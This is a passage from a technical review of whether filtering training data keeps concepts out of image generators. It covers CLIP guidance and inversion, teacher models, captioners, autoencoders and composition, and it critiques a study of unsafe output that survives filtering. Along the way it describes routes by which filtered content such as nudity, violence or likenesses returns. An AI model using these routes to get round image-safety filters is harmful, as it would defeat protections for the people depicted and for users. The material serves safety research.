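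Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $c$ the prompt, $f$ CLIP's image encoder and $g$ its text encoder. The product $f(x_t)\cdot g(c)$ is high when the picture matches the prompt, and its gradient gives the pixel changes that would increase it fastest. $\Sigma_\theta$ is the variance of the denoiser's estimate, and $s$ sets the strength of the correction. Many small corrections towards "a happy person" can add up to a face, even though CLIP doesn't generate images itself.

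GLIDE (filtered) produced some recognizable facial expressions and some hateful imagery when guided by an unfiltered CLIP. The same CLIP did about as well guiding a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a standard research collection, and those pictures were often more recognizable. This suggests that releasing GLIDE (filtered) added little to what people could already do. Even so, CLIP evidently supplied something the filter had kept out, since GLIDE (filtered) drew no people alone but drew face-like things with CLIP. However, Nichol and colleagues give examples rather than counts, and the face-like things were far from convincing portraits.

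Human raters found pictures made with CLIP guidance less realistic than those made with classifier-free guidance, and a worse match for their prompts, even though the CLIP-guided pictures got higher CLIP scores. The researchers suspect that CLIP guidance produces adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways that raise the CLIP score without making them look more like the prompt.

OpenAI tried to address this route by training a second CLIP model on filtered data. On the prompts the team tried, guiding the generator with this model produced images of people and violence no better than those produced with existing public CLIP models. This comparison tests whether the release made matters worse, but not whether the filtered CLIP had lost the concept. Someone who has the generator's weights can also pair it with an unfiltered CLIP. Keeping the weights private is more effective, because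 guidance has to intervene at every step of generation, and a user who receives only finished pictures can't do that. Such a user can still have CLIP pick the best of several hundred pictures, but only from what the generator already draws.

#### Changing the generator without pictures

Guidance must run every time someone makes a picture. Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, used CLIP to change a generator's weights instead, so that the new concept remains after CLIP is gone. They started with StyleGAN2, an older type of generator that turns a random vector $w$ into a picture in one pass and takes no prompt. To turn a generator of dogs into a generator of cats, they made two copies, froze one and trained the other to minimize

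$$L = 1 - \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{|\Delta I|\,|\Delta T|},\qquad \Delta T = g(\text{"cat"}) - g(\text{"dog"}),\qquad \Delta I = f(G_{\text{train}}(w)) - f(G_{\text{frozen}}(w)).$$

$\Delta T$ is the direction from "dog" to "cat" among CLIP's text vectors, and $\Delta I$ is the change in the picture's vector from the frozen copy to the trained one. The directional loss is zero when the two point the same way. A simpler loss, which only raised each picture's match with "cat", produced adversarial patterns or nearly identical pictures. The directional loss makes both less likely because each dog picture has to change in the same direction from its own starting point.

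Training typically took minutes and used no pictures of the target, yet raters preferred the resulting cats to those from most of the competing methods that trained on five or ten real cat photographs. This method needs only two phrases and a recognizer, whereas the fine-tuning that restored filtered concepts in Creţu and colleagues' experiments needed example images, which for some concepts are illegal to possess.

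Gal and colleagues' method has limits that matter for filtering. They note that CLIP can supply only concepts it has observed, so a CLIP model from 2021 would presumably have been no help with Sprigatito. The method works best for styles and fine detail, struggles with large changes of shape, and usually needs a generator already trained on something fairly similar. Even a dog generator converted to cats still produced some dogs and some in-between animals, and removing them took a further step.

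#### Pictures from CLIP alone

CLIP can produce pictures without any generator. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random pixels and adjusted them to solve

$$\max_x\; \cos\big(f(A(x)),\, g(c)\big) - R(x).$$

$A$ applies a random change at each step, such as a shift in color or added noise, so that the match cannot depend on a fragile pattern of pixels. $R$ penalizes grainy pictures and extreme pixel values. The researchers began with pictures 64 pixels a side and enlarged them to 128 and then 224 during optimization.

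Prompts with celebrities' names produced recognizable likenesses. Harmless prompts sometimes produced sexual images, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 94 of 100 pictures made from one actress's name. The checker is also based on CLIP, so it may have reacted to patterns that a person would not see as nudity, but Kazemi and colleagues did see partial nudity in some pictures. The checker flagged notably fewer pictures with a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and more again with one trained on LAION-400M, in which other researchers had found explicit images. The recognizer's training data therefore seems to matter.

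In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) considerably improved image quality by optimizing a picture at many resolutions at once, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. This required no extra training.

These results make it harder to separate knowledge of how to recognize a concept from knowledge of how to render it. CLIP's image encoder wasn't trained to generate images, but it responds to enough visual detail for an optimizer to work backwards to a particular actor's face. The text encoder can't be used this way because it takes in no pixels for an optimizer to adjust. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder for its prompts, but a user can download the matching image encoder.

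### Teachers that act only during training

A perceptual loss or a feature-alignment loss brings a pretrained vision model into the denoiser's training. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, introduced REPA, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{denoise}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{sim}\big(f(x)_n,\; h(u_n)\big)\right].$$

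The teacher $f$, for example DINOv2, receives the clean training image $x$ and outputs a vector for each of its $N$ patches. The denoiser receives the noisy version and computes an internal vector $u_n$ for each patch, which a small trainable network $h$ maps to the teacher's format. The loss falls as the mapped vectors become more similar to the teacher's. With REPA, a denoiser needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match one trained without it for 7 million steps.

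In REPA, the image $x$ always comes from the denoiser's own training set. If a filter has removed every zebra, the teacher never receives one and cannot supply a zebra's vector. LPIPS and the DINOv2 perceptual loss have the same restriction, because they also compare the denoiser's output with training images. CLIP guidance is riskier because a user can name the filtered concept in the prompt.

A teacher could still pass on information about the filtered concept indirectly. Learning to distinguish horses from zebras may have partly shaped DINOv2's features for horses, so that they encode stripes and body shape in separate directions. A denoiser that copies these features might later be able to generate a striped horse more easily.

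Neither of the two studies that use these teachers measured whether this happens. Yu and colleagues measured training speed, picture quality and how well the denoiser's internal vectors support recognition, but they did not filter out a concept. Friedrich and colleagues did filter their data, but they used REPA and both perceptual losses in every run, so they could not isolate the teachers' effect. A direct test would train two denoisers on the same filtered images, one with a teacher that had learned the concept and one with a teacher that had not. Until then, a developer can omit the teacher or train it on filtered images, but either choice loses much of the computation the teacher saves.

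### Captions and images from unfiltered models

A captioning model can pass on words and links between words and pictures. *CommonCanvas*, a family of generators trained on openly licensed photographs, depended on this. The photographs mostly lacked usable captions, so the developers had a pretrained model, BLIP-2, write them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls the technique "telephoning" and describes it as a type of transfer learning. With about 70 million images, less than 3% of LAION-2B, one CommonCanvas model matched Stable Diffusion 2 overall, though the family did worse on some subjects, such as faces. (Whether the captioner's own training data creates licensing problems is a separate question.)

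A captioner can help the denoiser learn a filtered concept from images that the filter missed, though captions alone can't show it what the concept looks like. Suppose a detector overlooks a photograph of a teenager originally captioned "summer 2014". A captioner may describe it as "a boy of about 14 on a beach", and the denoiser can then link the boy to those words. Verma and colleagues found that many web captions name things that their images don't show. Better captions would leave fewer such mismatches, so the denoiser might need fewer images to learn a concept.

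The same captions can make filtering easier. To build a photograph-only generator, *Opt-In Art* first searched captions from LLaVA, a vision-language model, for words about art. This removed 4.7% of the image-caption pairs. Using CLIP to compare the images with art-related terms removed another 16.7%. A developer who does not trust the captioner can search its output for the concept's name and for descriptions of it, which is much easier than searching a denoiser's weights.

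Synthetic images can carry visual form directly. According to *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023), pictures from other AI models can and do leak human art styles from those models' training data. A developer who trains a generator only on such pictures may teach it an artist's brushwork even if the dataset contains no human artwork.

A filter can inspect synthetic images like any others, so this route mainly concerns concepts that are hard to detect, such as a faint trace of a style. Some evidence suggests that synthetic images are not the main problem for nudity and violence. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced their synthetic images with filtered photographs from the web, the rate of unsafe output rose. The two collections differed in other ways, so the synthetic images may still have carried traces of these concepts.

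### Knowledge from a frozen language model

A language model may contain information about a concept that never appeared in the image generator's captions. Pan, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries*, designed a connection to make that information available to the generator. They fed a frozen vision-language model the prompt and a set of trainable vectors called queries, which pick up information about the prompt as they pass through the model. A small trainable network, the connector, converts the results into vectors that a diffusion model can use in place of its usual text vectors. The researchers trained the queries and the connector with the ordinary denoising loss on 25 million image-caption pairs.

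On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects in the requested colors and numbers, 64 trained queries scored 0.56 and random queries scored 0.35. Training the language model as well, with the diffusion model frozen, raised the score slightly, to 0.58. When the researchers trained the diffusion model too, the score was 0.61 whether or not the language model was frozen.

Their best-known example is a request for the flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located. The language model worked out which flag was meant, and the system drew the flag of the United States. A user can therefore reach a concept without naming it, which is a serious problem for a developer who relies on blocking certain words. The example does not show that a language model can give a denoiser the ability to draw a flag, because the diffusion model had ordinary, unfiltered training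 and could presumably draw that flag already.

#### When knowledge fails to reach the picture

Later work found that even this kind of help is unreliable. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin et al., 2025) tested systems that combine a language model with an image generator. Some prompts required arithmetic, such as a request for as many erasers as 3 − 2. Others gave a chain of invented rules, such as A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and asked for the animal that A represents. BAGEL, which closely integrates the two parts, averaged 3% when it had to draw immediately and 51% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

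The researchers also fine-tuned the language part on profiles of fictional characters and then asked for pictures based on them. Most designs failed to use the new facts, but written reasoning again helped substantially. Systems that extract information with queries, as MetaQueries does, showed some ability to retrieve the facts without written reasoning. Written reasoning probably works by turning a hard prompt, such as a puzzle, into an easy one, such as "one cat". The image generator must still have learned what a cat looks like.

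#### Removing a concept from the drawing lessons only

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, comes closest to a direct test of the filtering problem. Using computer-generated scenes of simple objects, they trained each network to draw a scene from text, describe it, and answer questions about it. In some runs they removed one concept, such as yellow, from the drawing examples but kept it in the descriptions and questions. They compared these runs with a baseline that had the concept in all three tasks and a control that had it in none. A vision-language model then judged 100 pictures per concept.

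For colors and shapes, the network drew the missing concept no better than the control did. It had learned to answer questions about yellow objects but still could not draw one. The networks did better than the control on spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects, so some of what they had learned from descriptions and questions carried over to their drawings.

The researchers also checked whether the networks had the knowledge but weren't using it. They trained the networks for 2,000 more steps on data that included the missing concept. Networks that already recognized a color learned to draw it no faster than networks that had never encountered it, and those that already recognized a shape learned to draw it only slightly faster.

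If this pattern holds, a language model should help most when the filtered concept is a new arrangement of things the denoiser can already draw, and least when the concept looks new. But the experiment used only a few colors and shapes, and a denoiser trained on web images has far more related material to build on. The experiment's networks also learned to recognize and draw at the same time, so a frozen encoder might behave differently.

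Filtering the language model's data would close the route but would be very expensive. Checking its output is cheaper. If the language model writes out its reasoning or rewrites the prompt, as in Microsoft's Lens, an ordinary prompt filter can inspect the text. Queries produce only vectors, so a developer would have to train a classifier to inspect them.

### The autoencoder

Developers usually train the autoencoder on broad data. If $E$ compresses an image and $D$ decompresses it, then $D(E(x))$ is close to $x$ for nearly any photograph $x$, including photographs of things that a filter removed from the denoiser's data. At least one compressed grid therefore still decompresses into an image of a zebra.

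The decoder holds only a weak form of knowledge about zebras. It can produce a zebra image if the denoiser gives it the right compressed grid, much as a computer screen can display a zebra if it receives the right pixels. The decoder receives no prompt, and only a tiny fraction of the possible grids decompress into anything meaningful.

Filtering the autoencoder's training data would probably achieve little, because the autoencoder can reconstruct things that were not in that data. Creţu and colleagues' experiment with Sprigatito gives some evidence of this. Fine-tuning the denoiser alone was enough to make the system draw the character, so the unchanged autoencoder must have been able to decompress a picture of Sprigatito without having trained on any.

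*Opt-In Art* is a second case. Its developers trained the autoencoder from scratch on their filtered photographs. They later adapted the generator to an artist's style by changing only the denoiser, and the system imitated paintings well. The autoencoder had evidently learned enough from photographs to handle brushstrokes.

A user can also supply an image of the filtered concept. Many systems let people upload an image and change part of it. The autoencoder then compresses whatever the image shows, and the denoiser only has to fill in the part being changed. Nichol and colleagues noted that GLIDE (filtered) could still fill in missing regions of a picture, and they left the potential for misuse to further research. Filtering the training data can't stop users from uploading such images, so blocking them requires a check on uploads.

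Some newer designs give this part of the system a larger role. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) describes representation autoencoders, which compress images with a frozen recognition model such as DINOv2 and train only the decoder. The denoiser then works directly in the recognition model's vectors, where similar concepts lie close together, so it might reach a filtered concept by going slightly beyond a familiar one. The experiments from Meta and Oxford give some reason to doubt that this is easy. Their main setup used this type of design, and the recognition model had presumably learned about yellow objects, but the networks still failed to draw a color missing from their drawing examples.

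### Closing nearly every route at once

The photograph-only generator is also an example of dealing with all of these parts together. Its developers trained both the autoencoder and the denoiser on 9.1 million filtered photographs. They replaced CLIP with BERT, which had learned about art from text but had not been trained on images. A manual check of 10,000 images found that the filter had reduced the share containing any art from 3.15% to about 0.7%, and that none of the remaining art was a painting. LLaVA's captions were the main part that still relied on a vision model trained without such a filter.

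Training took 11,432 hours on A100 processors, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the generator produced lower-quality images of ordinary subjects. Its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 23.6 on the everyday photographs in COCO, against 12.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on about 600 million images. So an academic team can build a generator with almost no unfiltered parts, but a company would have to build one on a much larger scale to compete.

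### Composition needs no leak

Even a fully filtered system can produce a concept that never appeared in its training images. For example, a generator trained on images of red squares and blue circles may be able to draw a red circle. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), an early controlled study of this ability, notes that diffusion models can draw objects that do not exist but fail unpredictably on combinations that seem no harder.

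Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how often diffusion models generalize such skills. They trained small models from scratch on computer-drawn pictures, 64 pixels a side, with known values for size, position, rotation, number, shape and color. The models received these values as numbers or labels and worked directly on pixels, so no pretrained text encoder or autoencoder could leak concepts into them. The researchers checked the results with simple image-processing programs.

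For each pair of properties, the researchers trained on some combinations and tested on the rest. Every individual value appeared in training, so a failure could not be due to an unfamiliar color or shape. They repeated each experiment with six random starting points. The table shows accuracy on the unseen combinations for one property of each pair, usually the harder one, as the share of combinations in the training set rises.

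| Pair | Property scored | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and position | Color | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Color and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Color and number | Number | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
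| Shape and number | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Models trained on three-quarters of the combinations got most of the remaining ones right. The exception was shape with number, where most of the pictures had touching objects that the checking program counted as one.

When Sethi and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, including more combinations raised accuracy, but including more examples of each combination did not consistently help. In a further test with about 15,000 images, accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colors and 100% when it had appeared in six or more.

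Suppose a developer deletes every picture that shows two things together and keeps the pictures that show only one of them. If each thing still appears in many other settings, the generator is in much the same position as these models at high coverage, where composition worked best. Removing the few pictures that show both may therefore do little to stop the generator from combining them, however accurate the detector is.

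Removing a value altogether was more effective. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels, but all the models failed at 27 pixels and above. Overall, they correctly drew 51.5% of the sizes, 29.7% of the positions and 52.5% of the numbers outside the training ranges. A pretrained autoencoder did not supply the missing sizes, and using one lowered the figure for sizes to 7.1%, partly because the compressed pictures gave the denoiser fewer positions to work with.

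Filtering out children likewise removes one end of the age range. A model that could extrapolate slightly below the youngest adults in its data would draw teenagers rather than young children, as Creţu and colleagues' filtered generators did. Extrapolation would explain this result even if the filter missed no images and the text encoder contributed nothing, although a circle's radius is a much simpler property than a person's age.

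Two other studies suggest that success depends on how a model learns as well as on its data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes generators trained on photographs of faces with four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair color and smile. Generators trained with a continuous objective, as in diffusion, combined these attributes more successfully than those that predicted discrete codes. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested diffusion models on requests for more objects than any training image contained. In the models that succeeded, each part of a picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed.

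Composition can weaken a filter even if no one can predict which combinations of concepts will work, because an attacker can try many. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that composition accounts for much of the unsafe output that remains after they remove every flagged image. A developer can make composition harder by completely removing one of the concepts being combined, as OpenAI did with people in GLIDE (filtered), but this makes the model somewhat less useful.

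## Whether the frozen text encoder explains the unsafe output that filtering leaves

For the first version of *No Safe Dose*, dated 27 May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator after removing every image that a classifier labeled unsafe. For about one test prompt in six, the generator still produced a picture that the same classifier flagged. They attributed these pictures to the frozen text encoder. A later version reports the same main experiment, but after running more experiments, they point mainly to the denoiser, which they suspect combines harmless things into unsafe pictures.

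"Unsafe" here covers hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. The researchers did not train or test on illegal material, and a classifier's label does not indicate whether a picture is legal.

### One generator, seven training sets

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images, all of them synthetic. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks images against a safety policy, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The contamination rate of a set of $N$ images is

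$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i),$$

where $A(x_i)$ is 1 if LlavaGuard flags image $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome $q$ is the probability that a judge flags the picture that the trained generator makes for a test prompt.

Adding unsafe images to a collection raises both their share and their number. To separate the two, the researchers built seven training sets, some of which match in share and differ in number, or the reverse. They trained the same generator, PRX-1.2B from the company Photoroom, on each set with identical settings and a frozen text encoder, the 2-billion-parameter T5Gemma. The study closely follows the recipe in Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026), which explains that this version has no autoencoder because it works directly on pixels. An unfiltered autoencoder therefore can't be the source of any unsafe output in this experiment.

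The test set had 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, 1,000 for each category. Many came from platforms such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts. Four classifiers labeled the images: LlavaGuard, LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma-2 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The rates below are from LlavaGuard unless stated otherwise.

| Training set | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
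|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million, flagged images removed | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million, unmodified | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million, unsafe images duplicated | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million, unsafe images duplicated | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million, random sample | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 100,000, random sample | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
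| 1 million, including all 96,000 unsafe | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Unsafe output rises with contamination of the training data and then levels off. On safe prompts, it stays near 1% regardless of the training data, so most users would never notice the difference.

The share of unsafe images in the training data seems to matter more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when they were part of the full collection and 26.2% when they were part of a set of one million. Every run used about 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so each unsafe image appeared about three times with the full collection and 26 times with the smaller set. To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, the researchers trained another generator for twice as long with the share at 0.6%. Its rate of unsafe output hardly changed (18.4% to 18.8%), whereas doubling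 the share to 1.2% added 1.6 percentage points.

They summarize the results with a Hill curve, a standard dose-response formula. With both rates in percent, it is

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}.$$

At $p = 5$ the formula gives 25.5%, which matches the measured value. The formula has four adjustable numbers and the experiment tested only four contamination rates, so the close fit is not much evidence for this particular shape. But unsafe output clearly rises fastest at low contamination, so a small number of images that the filter misses could matter.

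### What the filter removed and what it left

On adversarial prompts, filtering the unmodified collection lowered unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. The researchers report a reduction of about 35%, but they measure it from the 5% set, which they made by duplicating unsafe images. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality.

The effect of filtering varied by category. Images flagged for nudity fell from 4.5% of all output to 2.7%, while those flagged for violence fell only from 5.5% to 5.0%. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, yet removing them lowered that category's share of output by less than a percentage point. The researchers suggest that training examples matter most for things with a specific look, and that the text encoder might be the main influence on categories that depend on context, such as hate and self-harm.

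The evidence for the second half of that suggestion is weak. Hate and self-harm did not rise steadily with contamination, but both more than doubled between 0% and 9.6%, a larger relative increase than nudity's. Both are also rare. Self-harm accounted for only 18 to 82 of each 10,000 pictures at the full scale. To reach 9.6% contamination, the researchers added equal numbers of duplicates from each category, so the roughly 190 self-harm images must have appeared hundreds of times each. This is little evidence of how the generator would respond to a larger variety of such images.

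When the measured contamination rate is zero, 16.6% of the output is still unsafe. This residual floor depends heavily on which judge is used. For the same pictures, LlamaGuard-3 and the Stable Diffusion checker both gave 9.2%, and ShieldGemma-2 gave 19.3%. A denoiser three times larger had nearly the same floor, 16.3%.

The unsafe output that remains after filtering also depends on chance. When the researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each through the filtered generator, 57% of prompts never produced a flagged picture, 2% always did, and the rest did sometimes. Someone who tried each prompt up to 16 times could therefore get a flagged picture from about two prompts in five.

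### Changing the text encoder

If the text encoder causes the unsafe output that remains after filtering, a different encoder should change how much remains. The researchers retrained the generator with OpenAI's CLIP and with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to move unsafe captions towards safe ones.

| Text encoder | Unmodified data | Filtered data | Filtered, LlamaGuard-3 | Filtered, ShieldGemma-2 | Filtered, Stable Diffusion checker |
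|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% | 7.7% | 17.2% | 9.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

The researchers emphasize that Safe-CLIP lowers the floor by 42% compared with T5Gemma, but those two encoders differ in much more than safety training. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of a prompt and T5Gemma accepts 256, according to the team's model card *Dose-Response C1 (8M-0%) with CLIP* (published under the account name anonym371). The generator with CLIP therefore never receives the end of a long prompt, which may be where the unsafe part is. CLIP is the fairer baseline because Safe-CLIP started as a copy of it and was paired with the same kind of denoiser. Compared with CLIP, Safe-CLIP lowers the floor by 35%, from 14.7% to 9.6%.

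#### How much could be chance

Each encoder swap relies on one training run per dataset. To measure variation between runs, Friedrich and colleagues trained the T5Gemma generator with four more random seeds at two contamination rates, then tested each generator with five sets of starting noise. At 1.2% contamination, all 25 measurements fell between 20.6% and 22.9%. At 0%, they ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, and the averages for the five training runs ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%.

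Some of that spread may be a copying error. In the published table, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers in the same order at both contamination rates, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 10,000 pictures per measurement, changing only the starting noise should move the rate by about half a point, but in the table one generator ranges from 11.4% to 19.6%. When the researchers retrained generators with two of the seeds for the later version and tested them on 4,000 prompts, both had a rate of 15.6%. The other three seeds had averaged between 18% and 19%, so differences of a few points between training runs still seem possible.

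On filtered data alone, the two-point gap between T5Gemma and CLIP could easily be noise. The comparison on unmodified data is more reliable because the runs varied so little. CLIP's 18.5% is below all 25 of T5Gemma's measurements, and Safe-CLIP's 13.0% is far below them. Safe-CLIP's rate was lower than ordinary CLIP's by 5.1 points on filtered data and 5.5 points on unmodified data, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

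### The case against the encoder

The first version's argument has roughly these steps:

1. The filter removed the unsafe images from the denoiser's training data.
2. The trained generator still produces unsafe pictures.
3. The text encoder had learned from web text that included unsafe material.
4. Therefore, the remaining unsafe output comes from what the encoder learned.

The first version hedges in places. Its abstract names the encoder only as an example of the other components, and it says that some "emergent" ability may explain why no encoder brought the rate to zero. The introduction and conclusion are more definite. The introduction says that T5Gemma "encodes unsafe semantic associations that manifest independently of the training images", and the conclusion describes the floor as "rooted in the text encoder's own pretraining".

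Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth follows only if nothing else could have produced the unsafe pictures. The Safe-CLIP result was supposed to rule out other causes. The researchers also noted that the small and large denoisers had nearly the same floor, which would make sense if it came from the encoder they shared. But the two denoisers also shared their training images, which could explain the similar floor instead.

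### Images that the filter missed

"Zero contamination" only means that LlavaGuard flagged nothing in the training set. For the later version, Friedrich and colleagues also checked the images with the other three classifiers, then trained new generators on stricter and different "clean" sets.

| Training images | Number | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
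| Passed by all four classifiers | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Passed by LlavaGuard | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Passed by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Real web images passed by LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

Requiring all four classifiers to agree that an image was safe removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, mostly because LlamaGuard-3 is so strict. The remaining unsafe output fell by three points. The gap was only 1.5 points between two sets of 769,000 images each that were filtered differently, and a gap that small could be due to variation between training runs.

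The researchers also argue that few unsafe images can have slipped through, because at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original clean set. They consider this far too little to explain an output rate of 13–23%. Their dose-response results weaken this argument, since a contamination rate of 1.2% added four points. Leftover images may well account for the three points that the stricter filter removed.

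The 13.6% is better evidence because every image in that training set had passed four different classifiers, but it doesn't prove that the set was clean. Verma and colleagues' estimates suggest that a generator can learn a face or a style from a few hundred images, which is about one in 20,000 of the images in this set. But unsafe content is more varied than a single face, so the missed images would have to account for unsafe output across many categories. The set was probably clean enough that missed images are not the whole explanation.

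### Real images and a fixed encoder

The researchers took the real web images from MONET, a public collection, and left out its synthetic part. They wanted to check whether the floor was caused by training on synthetic images, some of which might carry traces of unsafe content from the models that made them. Real images should then have lowered the floor, but they raised it to 23.1%.

Unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed are unlikely to explain the increase. The other three classifiers flagged about 5% of the real images that LlavaGuard had passed, compared with 14.7% of the synthetic ones. The size of the collection doesn't explain the increase either, because the smaller set of 769,000 synthetic images produced only 15.3%.

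This result also counts against the encoder as the main cause. The encoder and test prompts were the same in all five rows of the table, yet the floor ranged from 13.6% to 23.1%. Training images can therefore change the floor by nearly ten points even when they have all passed a safety filter. However, the real images had different captions, written by another model, and the researchers trained only one generator on them. The real images may also show more varied bodies, objects and situations, which would give a denoiser more to combine.

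### Whether the flagged pictures are unsafe

The second premise, that the filtered generator still produces unsafe pictures, relies on automated judges, and results from early in training give some reason to doubt them. After 12,500 steps, the generators produced only noise, which LlavaGuard never flagged. After 25,000 steps, it flagged 33.5% of the filtered generator's pictures and 33.7% of those from the generator trained on unmodified data. The filtered generator's rate then fell to 24.1% at 37,500 steps, 18.4% at 50,000 and 15.6% at 100,000.

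The classifier probably mistook the generator's half-formed bodies for injuries or nudity, since it would be odd for a generator to learn about violence and nudity from filtered data and then forget half of it. The researchers saw something similar when they fine-tuned the Safe-CLIP generator for too long and its images degraded into artifacts that LlavaGuard flagged.

The model probably still produces some malformed pictures at the end of training. Photoroom reports "occasional weird anatomy" from a PRX model that it trained with batches four times as large. A strange body might look like gore in a picture of a fight, even though it might pass in an innocent scene.

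But malformed pictures probably don't explain all the unsafe output that remains after filtering. The generators were rarely flagged on safe prompts, and all four judges rated the filtered generator safer than the ones trained on more unsafe images. Further training on attractive pictures should have reduced the problem, but it made it worse, as described below. Having people review a few hundred of the flagged pictures would give a much better estimate of how many are actually unsafe.

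### Removing an "unsafe direction"

Nobody seriously doubts the third premise, since T5Gemma learned from web text on a huge scale. What matters is whether the denoiser uses what the encoder learned about unsafe things. To test this, the researchers averaged the T5Gemma vectors of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe prompts, and took the difference $u$ as the "unsafe direction". They then removed it from every vector $v$ that reached the denoiser:

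$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u.$$

Removing the unsafe direction did not reduce the unsafe output that remained after filtering. The rate was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after it, each with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Removing a random direction of matching size gave 15.4%.

This rules out only a simple version of the encoder explanation, in which one direction carries the general idea of "unsafe" and the denoiser depends on it. Suppose an encoder represented each prompt with two numbers, using (1, 0) for nudity, (0, 1) for weapons and (0, 0) for every safe prompt. The average unsafe vector is (0.5, 0.5), so $u$ points diagonally between nudity and weapons. Removing $u$ turns nudity into (0.5, −0.5) and weapons into (−0.5, 0.5), and leaves safe prompts at (0, 0). The three vectors still differ, so a denoiser could still treat them differently.

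Real encoders seem to spread unsafe meanings much more widely. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, collected 30 unsafe terms in each of seven categories and measured the effective rank of their vectors, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. The effective rank was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. These figures partly reflect the length of the word list, because 210 terms can't spread over more than 210 directions. Even so, no small set of directions captured most of the unsafe terms.

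Park and colleagues also built a set of directions from six of the categories and found that it covered the seventh much less well than the six it came from. Adding more directions did not close the gap. Removing more directions also increasingly damaged harmless neighboring concepts, such as medical emergencies and combat sports. They found the same trends in T5 and in a larger OpenCLIP encoder, so T5Gemma may well be similar.

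A single direction can still be enough to detect unsafe prompts. A linear classifier in the same study caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not trained on. *DTVI* (2026), a method for making image generators safer, relies on this separability and removes one direction per category from the prompt's vectors. It then pushes the result away from the average unsafe prompt, because the altered vectors may still lie close to unsafe ones. A classifier can work from one difference between safe and unsafe prompts, so removing that difference can leave others that the denoiser may respond to.

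A stronger test would remove directions from the text encoder's embeddings until no classifier could distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones, then measure again how much unsafe output remains. The result might be hard to interpret. Unsafe and harmless meanings share so many directions that the generator might stop producing unsafe images only because it could no longer follow its prompts.

### Knowledge or redirection in Safe-CLIP

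The best evidence for the encoder explanation is that less unsafe output remains with Safe-CLIP, but this result has a simpler interpretation. If the encoder turns a request for a bloody fight into something close to a request for a friendly one, the denoiser will draw fewer bloody fights, whether its ability to draw them came from the encoder or from its own training images.

The results with unmodified data support this interpretation. If an ordinary encoder supplied what filtering had removed, the choice of encoder should matter more after filtering, when the denoiser has trained on fewer unsafe examples. But switching from CLIP to Safe-CLIP lowered unsafe output by about the same amount with filtered data (5.1 points) as with unmodified data (5.5 points). The relative reduction was slightly larger after filtering (35% compared with 30%), so this evidence is only suggestive.

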